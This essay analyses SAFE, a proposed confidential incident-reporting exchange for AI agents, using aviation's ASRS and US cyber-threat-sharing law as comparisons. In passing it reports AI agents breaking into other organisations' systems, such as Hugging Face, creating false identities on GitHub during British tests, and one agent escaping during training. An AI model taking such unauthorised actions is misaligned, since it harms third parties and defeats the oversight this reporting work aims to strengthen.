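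The draft recommends independent governance, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings, and the same process for open and proprietary systems. Governments could attend only as "non-controlling observers". It is less clear who would hold the reports. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* argues that SAFE has neither an independent holder for the data nor a formally adopted governance structure. A developer deciding whether to submit its agents' credentials and logs would want to know who could read them, particularly when Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon are among its suppliers or competitors.

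### Why preserved logs create legal risk

SAFE promises confidentiality within the exchange but no protection from anyone outside it. Axios reports that it has no formal safe harbour, and according to draft text quoted by TinyFish, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". The security company Mitiga describes the scheme as non-punitive, which is true only in the sense that SAFE itself would not punish a company for reporting.

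Suppose a member's agent breaks into an American hospital's records. The member preserves the agent's prompts, traces and credentials, notifies the hospital and files a confidential report with SAFE. If the hospital sues, its lawyers can use discovery to demand any relevant records the member holds, provided the request is proportionate to the case. The member cannot refuse just because it promised confidentiality or was promised it. A judge may order the hospital's lawyers to keep the records from the public, but the lawyers can still use them to prove their case. They can also subpoena SAFE for its copy of the report.

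Legal privilege would often fail to protect these records. American courts can shield documents that a company prepares because it expects litigation, but generally not documents it would have prepared anyway. A SAFE member would have promised to create these records whether or not it expected a lawsuit. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One, now a member of the alliance, to give plaintiffs a consultant's report on its 2019 data breach, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been much different without the prospect of lawsuits.

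SAFE creates only part of this exposure. A company that expects a lawsuit must already keep the relevant records, and a court can penalise it for destroying them, so the draft's evidence rule adds little when a serious incident is already public. The rule adds much more when nobody outside the company has noticed the incident, because the company might otherwise have let its logs expire on the usual schedule. Through the duty to notify, a potential plaintiff also learns that it has something to sue over.

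The invented figures used earlier give a rough estimate of the cost of membership. Disclosure costs 45, and exposure after concealment costs 80. Concealing an incident with a 10% chance of emerging has an expected cost of 8, so a promise to disclose it costs the company a net 37. A developer that expects ten such incidents a year would lose 370 by joining, while a security vendor that expects none would lose nothing. SAFE would therefore cost the least for companies with the least to report, unless membership brought enough goodwill or useful information to make up the difference.

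SAFE's guidance could also affect companies that don't join. If the exchange recommended a safeguard and most of the industry adopted it, a plaintiff could argue that any developer without it had been careless, because courts often consider industry practice when deciding what reasonable care required. A non-member would face this argument without having had a say in the recommendation.

### The alliance's reply

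The alliance expects companies to report anyway, because security firms already regularly share the addresses, malicious files and methods that attackers use. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy chief information security officer, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share.

However, most of that information concerns other people's wrongdoing. A company admits no fault by circulating a hacker's internet address, but a SAFE report may describe how the company's own agent broke into someone else's network. American law also gives some protection to companies that share cyber threat information, and SAFE has no equivalent. Soriano's evidence comes mostly from organisations that chose to take part. Lawyers at OpenAI or Google may have objected and kept their companies from joining.

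In a discussion of the draft, Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of Mitiga, distinguishes regimes meant for learning from regimes meant for disclosure. SAFE has elements of both, with a confidential report for learning and a public report, due within 30 days, for disclosure. A company that knows it may have to publish the facts in a month has a reason to write a guarded first report, and the exchange would learn less from it. The drafters could reduce this problem by letting SAFE publish only combined findings, but the public would then learn less about individual companies.

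### Accascina's objections to the governance

*Safe for Whom?*, published in CircleID by Gabriel Accascina, is the fullest critique of SAFE's governance. Accascina, a pilot and former official of the United Nations Development Programme, once clipped a corner of Class B airspace, the controlled airspace around a busy airport, after another transmission cut off part of a controller's instruction. He reported it to ASRS, the scheme SAFE's drafters take as their model. He trusted ASRS because the report went to NASA, a public body with no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the outcome. SAFE has no such intermediary. Its participating organisations would run it, and the draft mentions no international public institution.

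Accascina fears that the founders' assumptions will become permanent. The people who run the exchange will decide what counts as an incident, what evidence matters and how to classify failures, and these choices will be hard to undo after a pilot. He compares SAFE with ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses. ICANN grew out of a 1998 US government policy paper, to which he contributed, and the United States kept formal oversight of it until 2016. In his view the private sector was right to lead, but ICANN took almost twenty years to win the international legitimacy that its founders could have planned for at the start. He wants organisations from more countries to join SAFE before the pilot, with equal access to the tests.

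He also asks who would decide what the public learns. He proposes keeping reports confidential and publishing their lessons, with narrow, documented and temporary exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and warn of specific dangers, but it could not decide alone whether publication was safe. Otherwise a company might present an embarrassing lesson as a security risk, and developers outside the alliance would keep making mistakes that its members already understood. ASRS publishes its lessons for every pilot, including those who have never filed a report.

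Accascina wants bodies such as the OECD, which already monitors AI incidents, to help define categories and distribute lessons, and he urges them to ask for that role rather than wait for an invitation. He does not want the United Nations to run SAFE or read its confidential reports. The proposal is modest, and the rule on publication would improve the draft whoever governed the exchange. His case for international institutions is less certain, because they are slow and the exchange may need to send a warning within days.

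None of this would solve the liability problem. NASA's independence encourages pilots to report, but so does the limited immunity they get for filing promptly, as Justin Philip Flores observed in a comment below the essay. Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the same immunity after the summer's break-ins. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft go off course without a report from the pilot, whereas the public often knows only what an AI company chooses to reveal. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none existed, which is a much smaller benefit than the one ASRS gives pilots.

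### Where the known incidents came from

Every known break-in by an AI developer's model in 2026 involved a company outside the alliance. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of four organisations, Google's three, OpenAI's two and Meta's one. These figures leave out the accounts that OpenAI's models used on four other services. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also mentions an intrusion into a German wiki by an OpenAI agent, which would raise the total from ten to eleven if it was a separate event. The 19 unauthorised actions in the British tests all involved models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Flores's comment also mentions an escape during training by an agent called ROME from Alibaba, which is not a member either.

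In these cases, the alliance's members were mainly victims. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and the models in the British tests set up their false identities on GitHub. If SAFE had been in force with its present membership, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have been required to report to it. Hugging Face could presumably have filed a report, but it did not know whose model had attacked it until OpenAI got in touch.

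This does not prove that the members' models are safer. The four companies outside the alliance build many of the most capable models and test them hard for hacking ability, so they are more likely to have such incidents and to find them. They also came under pressure to search their logs after July. A member that never searched its logs would also have a clean record. Still, the split is consistent with adverse selection in a scheme without legal protection.

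### Why the leading developers may have stayed out

None of the absent developers is known to have given a public reason. Muncaster wrote that it was not clear why Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were missing. TechRadar's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) described OpenAI's absence as understandable, given its role in the Hugging Face attack, but could not explain the other two. The remaining evidence is circumstantial, consisting largely of what the companies signed, what they joined and what went wrong with their models.

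| Company | Open-weights letter of July 2026 | Founder of the Coalition for Secure AI, 2024 | In the alliance by October 2026 | Known break-ins by its models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Microsoft | Signed | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Google | Signed late | Yes | No | 3 |
| OpenAI | Signed late | Yes | No | 2 |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Yes | No | 4 |
| Meta | Signed | No | No | 1 |

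**Open models.** The alliance's support for open models is a good explanation for Anthropic's absence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that powerful open-weight models are harder to control because a developer cannot recall or update them after release. Five days before the launch, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about such models. Both also make their money by selling access to closed models, and both were preparing to go public. It would have been awkward for Anthropic to join a body that lobbied for the opposite policy.

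The explanation is weaker for the others. OpenAI and Google signed the open-weights letter over the weekend before the launch, and Meta was among the original signatories. Signing is a smaller commitment than joining, as The Next Web suggests when it contrasts OpenAI's support for the letter with its refusal to join an organisation that releases open tools. But Microsoft and Amazon joined even though they sell access to closed models, and Nvidia says in its post that the world needs both open and closed models. Disagreement about open models may have kept Anthropic out and made OpenAI hesitate, but it does not explain Meta's absence.

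Nvidia profits from almost any new model that needs chips, so a developer might suspect that an alliance it leads would favour more models from more companies. Google has a further reason for caution because it designs chips that compete with Nvidia's, although Amazon does too and still joined. Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* (2024) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the founders of the Coalition for Secure AI, an earlier security body that Google announced. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic evidently have no general objection to working with Nvidia, though they may object to Nvidia being in charge.

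The leading developers already had other places to meet. Besides the coalition, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had formed the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Meta and IBM launched the separate AI Alliance later that year without those four companies or Amazon, and ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* suggested that the Forum might be the reason. The precedent shows that absence from a rival's alliance is normal in this industry. But Microsoft belongs to the Forum and is also a founder of the Open Secure AI Alliance, so membership of one does not prevent membership of the other, though a developer that helps run its own forum has less to gain from a second.

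Fear of lawsuits cannot easily explain the absences on 27 July, because SAFE did not appear until 4 August. A company might have heard of the draft in advance, but nothing in the launch documents would have worried its lawyers. Fear of lawsuits is a stronger explanation for the months that followed, when developers considering membership could read in the draft that they might have to preserve evidence and notify victims without a safe harbour. Even then, SAFE was only a proposal, and it did not require existing members of the alliance to adopt it.

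OpenAI and Anthropic had also just published admissions that a plaintiff could use, so they were willing to accept some legal risk. But promising to report every future incident would give them less control over what they disclosed. In July their lawyers could review the facts, choose the wording and decide what to leave out, whereas under SAFE the companies would have to file within four business days, whatever the facts were. For two companies about to sell shares, breaking that promise could also lead to a complaint from investors.

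A developer that already reports to governments may not want to prepare another report for a private exchange. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the European Commission's AI Office as well as to the public. The overlap is smaller in the United States. Axios reported in September that state laws there did not cover what had happened at Hugging Face. Mistral joined even though European law also applies to it. The extra paperwork is probably irritating but not enough to keep developers away, and SAFE could remove most of it by accepting copies of official reports.

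Some developers may not have joined because they were not invited. The Next Web states that Z.ai received no invitation, but there is no similar report about the American developers. Nvidia put the alliance together in a hurry, and large companies may not have had time to approve membership before the launch. That would explain why Amazon joined later. By September the alliance's site, *AI security has to be built in the open*, had an enrolment link and invited companies, researchers and governments to join. A company that was still absent in October had either decided against membership or not thought it worth the effort.

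No single reason explains why all four companies stayed out of the alliance. The dispute over open models best explains Anthropic's absence. Joining was also awkward for OpenAI because Nvidia had built the case for the alliance around OpenAI's worst public failure. Google's and Meta's absence is harder to explain, and the evidence suggests at most that they had other forums and little to gain. Legal exposure probably did not keep the four companies out of the alliance in July, but it may keep them all from joining SAFE if the alliance adopts it.

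A safe harbour may not be enough to bring these developers in. It would reduce the legal risk of reporting for OpenAI or Google, but it would not change Anthropic's view of open weights. The alliance could address that objection more easily by separating SAFE from its lobbying for open models, so that a developer could report incidents without supporting a policy it opposes. This would also make SAFE more convincing as a neutral exchange, and the Linux Foundation's promise of neutrality is a step in that direction.

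### Credibility and uptake

The alliance grew quickly, but security specialists focused largely on who had not joined. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major developers "need to be at the table" and that the industry needed agreed rules on liability for agents that exceed their instructions. SAFE does not bring in those developers or set liability rules. Cybersecurity Dive likewise said it was unclear how widely the guidelines would be adopted, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which it called the two most influential companies in AI, were not members.

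Others doubted the whole approach. Gene Moody of the software company Action1 argued that anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can remove its safety controls, and someone who does so is unlikely to file reports with SAFE. John Strand, who owns a security testing firm, saw the alliance as one of many attempts to set industry standards before governments intervene. If he is right, members have some reason to make SAFE look strict, but less reason to put it into operation once the threat of legislation fades.

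Axios reported on September 9 that Congress had passed no law on how companies should report AI incidents, that the final version of a White House framework included no process for public reporting, and that the industry had no formal process of its own. The alliance's site still listed SAFE as a request for comments that month.

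## Aviation's confidential reporting system

SAFE models its exchange on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for most of the system, but the reports go to NASA. A pilot who files promptly can avoid a fine or suspension for an honest mistake.

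### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, high winds forced TWA Flight 514 to divert to Dulles airport, near Washington. The crew misunderstood their clearance and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The aircraft hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. In *Safety through confidentiality*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, says United also told the FAA, which replied that it "didn't know what to do with the information".

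The FAA started its own reporting programme in spring 1975. It promised not to discipline people who reported promptly, unless the case involved a crime, an accident, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Connell says the programme received no reports in six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that a regulator could not be the one to receive the reports and proposed NASA instead. William Reynard, an earlier director of ASRS, describes the problem more mildly in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, as "misgivings" about an enforcement agency collecting sensitive reports. NASA took over on 15 April 1976, and Billings, a NASA scientist, counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter of operation.

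This is the closest aviation comes to a test of whether immunity or a neutral recipient matters more. The FAA offered to waive penalties both before and after the change, but reports arrived only once NASA was receiving them. The test is imperfect. Connell also says that the FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, insisted on making the immunity "really strong", so the terms may have improved at the same time, and her figure of zero is a recollection from four decades later. Still, Reynard similarly thought that a reporting system might succeed without a waiver of penalties, but not without a promise that the regulator would never use the reports.

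### From report to published lesson

Suppose a first officer mishears an instruction and descends 500 feet too far. She fills in a form on NASA's website or mails a paper one. Her name and contact details go on a strip at the top, which NASA stamps with the date.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically with long experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. It leaves the names in both kinds of report. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, such as a misleading chart, the analysts remove the identifying details and send an alert to whoever can correct it, though NASA cannot order a correction.

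The analysts then group reports about the same event and choose some to study further. They may call the first officer to ask how the mistake happened. They do not check her story with the captain or the controller because, according to Reynard, the system's rules forbid it. Afterwards they return the strip to her as proof that she filed, delete the names of people and companies, and destroy the original. They also replace the name of her airport with the code "ZZZ".

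The anonymous version can then enter a public database, and extracts may appear in *Callback*, a free monthly newsletter. The FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share of reports that enter the database below 20%, and Connell put the share online at about 7%. Limited funding is probably one reason the share is so low. The National Academies put the annual cost of ASRS at roughly $3 million when it received 49,000 reports a year, or about $60 a report. By 2018 the number of reports had doubled, but Connell said funding had been flat since 1997. An AI exchange would pay far more per report if its analysts had to read an agent's full logs.

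### The penalty waiver

ASRS reporters have two legal protections. The first is a ban on using the report against them. Section 91.25 of the aviation regulations, which has the title *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, forbids the FAA's Administrator to use a report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, except where it concerns an accident or a crime. The second is the waiver, which applies when the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, for example from a controller. The circular that explains the scheme, FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), sets four conditions:

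- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence;
- no FAA enforcement action has found that the person committed a violation in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

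A pilot who meets all four conditions pays no fine and keeps flying, but the FAA can still record the violation. Shackelford's *FAA updates aviation safety reporting program* emphasises that the waiver removes only the sanction. A recorded violation would rule out another waiver for five years. AIN's *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (2007) found that many people thought they could file only one report every five years. They can file as many as they like, because only past violations count towards the limit.

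The ten-day deadline used to be stricter. AOPA explains that a pilot's first sign of a possible violation was often a call from an inspector several weeks after the flight, too late to file. In 2011 the FAA formally allowed the ten days to run from the date when the pilot knew or should have known of the violation. The phrase "should have known" would matter in AI, because a regulator might decide that Anthropic should have searched its logs sooner.

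Neither the regulation nor the circular protects anyone from private lawsuits, although Gailmard and colleagues list ASRS among the schemes that shield some reporters from civil suits. The "civil penalty" that the FAA waives is a fine, not damages, and section 91.25 binds only the FAA. Pilots get some practical protection because a plaintiff cannot obtain a document that NASA has destroyed, but the plaintiff can still question the pilot under oath.

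The issue seldom arises because ASRS excludes accidents, which are most likely to lead to lawsuits. Reynard notes that the vast majority of incidents create no liability. SAFE's position is different because most of what it asks members to report has already affected an outsider. OpenAI's early warnings would have suited ASRS, but the break-in at Hugging Face is closer to the events that ASRS passes on to investigators with the names attached.

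In 1979, the FAA narrowed the waiver after a dispute over whether people who filed reports needed it at all. Reynard believed that the original version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system, because the public also expected enforcement. Proposals to give AI companies immunity are likely to face the same pressure, probably sooner.

### Fifty years of results

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. The number of reports grew from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023. The FAA says in its circular that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA has an interest in saying so, but pilots' unions would have had good reason to publicise a breach.

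Fear of punishment explains only some of these reports. Connell said that about 42% did not involve a broken rule, so those reporters had no penalty to avoid. People who lack protection do seem to report less. According to the National Academies, controllers, who did not have the same immunity as pilots, supplied only about 1% of ASRS reports. In 2008 the FAA began a separate programme that gave controllers broad protection and let them send NASA a copy of their reports by ticking a box. Their share rose to almost 12%, though the tick box must account for some of the increase.

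Reports have also changed how people fly. When clearing an approach, controllers now tell the pilot to maintain a stated altitude, which addresses the confusion that led to the TWA crash. ASRS reports contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical stages of a flight. In California, pilots complained of blinding glare from the mirrors of a solar power plant. After NASA issued an alert, the mirrors were repositioned and the complaints subsided. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and move a marking that pilots could mistake for part of a taxiway.

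Most of these examples come from NASA or its former staff, and other people were working on the same problems. The best figures for the effect of alerts date from that first quarter of 1976, when Billings recorded 130 alerts, of which 108 had drawn a reply and 70 had led to some action. NASA accepts that nobody can count the accidents that reports prevented.

### Why voluntary reports cannot give accident rates

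The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and how many of them people choose to report. If incidents fall from 1,000 to 800 a year while the share reported rises from 20% to 30%, reports increase from 200 to 240, even though flying has become safer. The jump in controllers' reports after 2008 is a real case in which the reporting rules changed the count.

The reports are also unverified. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures. It therefore recommends using ASRS to find hazards, but not to measure trends or how common different problems are. A rise in reports to SAFE would be just as ambiguous, since it could reflect more dangerous agents, more members or more honest reporting.

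NASA tried to fill this gap with a survey that asked pilots directly about safety incidents, but a review advised against using the results to measure rates or trends (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*).

Collecting reports also achieves little if nobody studies them together. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concluded that safety data had already shown repeated close encounters there, but the FAA had not analysed them sufficiently or acted in time. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* reports that several systems had recorded thousands of such encounters. The FAA mostly reviewed them one at a time to see whether someone had broken a rule. Staff feared retaliation,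 and managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad".

The NTSB did not blame ASRS in its findings, and it is unclear how many of the warnings came through ASRS. But the FAA had half a century of experience with confidential reporting and still missed the pattern. SAFE's plan to look for failures that recur across companies is therefore at least as important as its rules for filing reports, and the plan needs people with the authority to act on what they find.

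### Individuals and companies

ASRS mainly protects individuals, whereas SAFE calls for companies to report on themselves. A pilot's greatest fear is usually losing the right to fly, and the FAA can remove that fear because it controls the licence. A company has more to fear from customers and courts, and a waiver like the FAA's would not restrain either.

Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation. A report of a first officer mishearing an instruction could have come from any of thousands of people, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A detailed account of an agent escaping a test would often identify its developer even without a name, and removing enough detail to prevent this might also remove what others could learn from the incident.

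A system closer to ASRS would take reports from employees of AI companies. The on-call staff who dismissed OpenAI's alert in June, or a colleague who disagreed with them, could have described it to a neutral body without waiting for the company to decide it mattered. But employees would worry mainly about their employer, and the FAA's waiver has no effect on employers. Employees would have to rely on anonymity, which offers little protection if only five people saw the alert.

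Airlines faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when American Airlines, its pilots' union and the FAA tested a scheme that involved the company more closely in employees' reports. The National Academies record that managers worried about liability and the airline's image, while pilots worried about discipline from both the airline and the FAA. Because some FAA officials strongly disliked the word "immunity", the agreement now says "regulatory incentive". The resulting Aviation Safety Action Program began in 1997. A committee from the FAA, the airline and the union reviews each report and must reach a consensus on what to do.

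By about 2010 nearly all American pilot groups had such a programme, and the FAA estimated that 90 to 95% of the reports described events it would not otherwise have known about. Airlines evidently accepted some legal risk in return for the information. They also got lessons they could apply directly to their own operations, which had long been difficult with ASRS. But the programme protects the employee who reports, and the airline has to deal with its own violations separately.

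### The FAA's programme for companies

The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme for those violations is a better comparison for SAFE. It covers airlines, aircraft manufacturers and other companies that hold FAA certificates. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) explains that qualifying companies receive a letter of correction instead of a fine.

The company must tell the FAA immediately, ordinarily within 24 hours of discovering the violation, and before the agency learns of it from another source. The violation must be inadvertent and must not raise a reasonable question about whether the company is qualified to operate. The company must stop the violation at once, then agree with its FAA inspector on a "comprehensive fix", which includes a timetable and a later audit of whether it worked. Companies that disclose a violation during an investigation, or in connection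 with an accident, ordinarily get no relief.

| | ASRS | Voluntary disclosure programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mostly individuals | Companies with FAA certificates |
| Who receives the report | NASA | The FAA |
| Deadline | 10 days after the person knew or should have known | Ordinarily 24 hours after discovery |
| Relief if the FAA already knows | Yes, if the report was on time | Usually none |
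| Benefit | No fine or suspension, though the FAA may record a violation | A letter of correction instead of a fine |
| Required repairs | None | A fix that the FAA accepts, with a follow-up audit |
| Public access | Anonymous versions of selected reports | Records exempt from public release |
| Protection from private lawsuits | None stated | None stated |

The programme offers a company much less than ASRS offers a pilot and requires more in return. This seems right, because a company can change the procedures that caused a violation, which a pilot often cannot do. The relief is also modest, as Kaplow and Shavell recommend, since the company still pays for the repairs. If the company does not complete them, the FAA can reopen the case.

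One criticism is that the FAA can withdraw the offer too easily. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that the agency can accept a confession, decide that it casts doubt on the company's qualifications and shut the company down. The FAA alone also decides whether a late disclosure counts, and a company that disagrees about the proposed fix can appeal only to a higher level within the agency. An AI company's lawyers would probably want firmer terms before they handed over an admission.

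Inspectors can also be too accommodating. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that dozens of its Boeing 737s had missed required fuselage inspections, then kept flying some of them with an FAA supervisor's knowledge. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2008 the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million. That May the FAA began requiring signatures from a company officer and an FAA office manager, so that an airline and a single friendly inspector could no longer handle a disclosure on their own.

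An AI version would need a regulator with detailed rules and the power to fine companies that break them, because a letter of correction helps a company only if it would otherwise face a fine. It would not protect companies from private lawsuits. But the central bargain, in which a company gets relief only if it reports early and proves that it has fixed the problem, could work in AI. SAFE already includes a request for an update on repairs after 90 days, but it offers companies nothing in return.

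### What outsiders can see

Aviation regulators can learn about incidents without relying on people to report their own mistakes. Controllers track aircraft on radar, transponders broadcast each aircraft's position, and recorders capture what happens on board. The FAA and the industry have also pooled safety data since 2007 in a programme called ASIAS. In testimony to Congress, Buckley credits the programme with more than 150 studies.

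This visibility helps make the ASRS waiver valuable. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that a controller may have noticed. Filing a report does not alert the FAA, since NASA keeps the pilot's identity secret, but it protects the pilot if the FAA finds out some other way. Filing takes a few minutes and the pilot does not incur D, the cost of disclosure, so even a small chance of exposure is reason enough to file.

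A company that reports to SAFE is in a much worse position than a pilot who reports an error. It must also notify the victim, so the incident cannot stay hidden. If it says nothing, the chance of exposure may be low, because the equivalent of radar tracks is the company's own logs. Victims sometimes notice an intrusion, as Hugging Face did, but a company has less reason than a pilot to expect to be caught.

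Many aviation reports involve no violation, so surveillance is not the only reason people report. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers and benefit directly when someone corrects a bad chart. An AI company gains less when a competitor avoids its mistake. If an independent body had regular access to developers' logs, companies would have a stronger reason to report incidents before that body found them. Without that access, even a generous waiver would mostly protect companies from penalties they do not expect to face.

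## Legal protection for sharing cyber threat information in the United States

Security teams already warn one another about attacks, which is partly why SAFE's backers expect AI companies to report incidents. A bank that finds new malicious software may send the details to competing banks the same day, and American law protects it for doing so. SAFE has no such safe harbour, so it will probably receive less information than its founders hope if companies share because of that protection, though the gap matters less if they would share anyway.

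Companies were sharing cyber threat information before Congress passed a law on it in 2015. Industries such as banking began setting up information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, in the late 1990s. Members send an ISAC warnings, and its staff analyse them and pass them on, often without the sender's name. The 2015 law told the government to build on existing arrangements, including what the U.S. Code calls "sector specific information sharing and analysis centers". *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Congress acted after discussing with interested parties whether sharing needed a protective framework. The law was therefore meant to widen an existing practice, particularly by bringing in the government.

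### What counts as threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects the sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information needed to describe or identify any of the following:

- probing of a system to find its weaknesses;
- a weakness in a system, or a way of exploiting it or defeating a security control;
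- a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in;
- a method of entering or controlling a system remotely without permission;
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of stolen data;
- any other attribute of a threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure.

A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a rule that blocks an attacker's internet address. The definition excludes measures that damage or enter someone else's system without consent, so a company cannot use the law to justify hacking back.

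Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets it do this by reviewing the material or using a technical filter. When sharing a fraudulent email, for example, the company would normally keep the sender's address and remove the name of the employee who received it. The duty covers only information the company knows to be personal at the time, so an honest oversight does not by itself end the company's legal protection.

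### What a company gains by sharing

A company that follows these rules cannot be sued for sharing or receiving an indicator. If a bank passes on records of suspicious traffic, a customer whose connection appears in them cannot sue over the disclosure. To keep this protection, companies that send indicators to the federal government electronically must generally use the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, with exceptions such as a regulated company's messages to its own regulator. The law also does not require companies to act on warnings, which should reassure those that receive thousands of them.

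Competitors may exchange cyber threat indicators and help one another deal with threats without breaking antitrust law. This exemption covers only sharing for a security purpose, not fixing prices, dividing up markets or organising boycotts. Two AI developers could rely on it to discuss a flaw that their agents had exploited, but probably not to agree on when to release their next models.

The remaining protections cover information shared with the government. Federal and state agencies must refuse public-records requests for the indicators they receive under the law. The U.S. Code also lets a company keep any legal privilege in material it gives to the federal government. No such rule covers material it gives to another company. This is a problem for a private exchange such as SAFE, because a company usually loses the privilege for its lawyers' advice when it shows that advice to outsiders.

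Regulators may not use cyber threat indicators shared with the government to take enforcement action over a company's "lawful activities", but they may use them when writing cybersecurity rules. Prosecutors may use the indicators to pursue several kinds of crime, including computer fraud.

Under *Construction and preemption* in the U.S. Code, a company must still make any report that another law requires and honour its contracts. For example, if an AI developer has promised a testing contractor confidentiality, the 2015 law does not release it from that promise.

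### Lapses and short extensions

Congress gave the law a ten-year term, and it expired on 30 September 2025. *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that Congress renewed it on 12 November, through 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for several days. The next renewal ran to 30 September 2026 and changed only the end date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Sharing that took place before a lapse stayed protected, but companies that shared during one had no assurance of protection.

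In September 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported another extension, to 11 December. On 8 December, while the law was still in force, the House introduced a spending bill that would extend it again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

Most of those involved want a longer renewal. The White House has favoured ten years, and in November banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to keep the protections until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The businesses cited AI threats as a reason for urgency (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and insists that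 any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Companies have to plan around the standoff even though it has little to do with whether the protections work.

Lawyers differ on how much the law's lapses and short renewals matter. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, told companies in February that they could still benefit from the law's protections. Davis Wright Tremaine was more cautious, writing that repeated lapses and short renewals made it hard for companies to know whether they could rely on the law. During the first lapse, Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* described a change that had "quietly reshaped" how organisations should approach sharing, and advised them to keep evaluating their practices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity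 Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) told companies to prepare for another lapse.

Mondaq's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, an article by lawyers at Wiley, makes the strongest claim for the law. It credits the law with enabling a better response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telephone networks. The FBI praised the collaboration between companies and agencies in that case, but the companies might have collaborated without the law, since they were under attack by a foreign government and had strong reasons to ask for help.

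### Participation in the government's sharing service

The best figures on sharing come from the government's own channel, Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that lets participants' computers exchange indicators in real time. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, the same initials as the law) set it up in 2016. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Homeland Security department's inspector general, gives the following numbers.

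| Year | All participants | Non-federal participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | 74 | Not given |
| 2017 | 188 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 million |

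Participation in the service almost tripled by 2020, then fell 65% by 2024. The 2015 law was in force throughout, so its later lapse cannot explain the fall. Legal protection was evidently not enough to keep companies participating.

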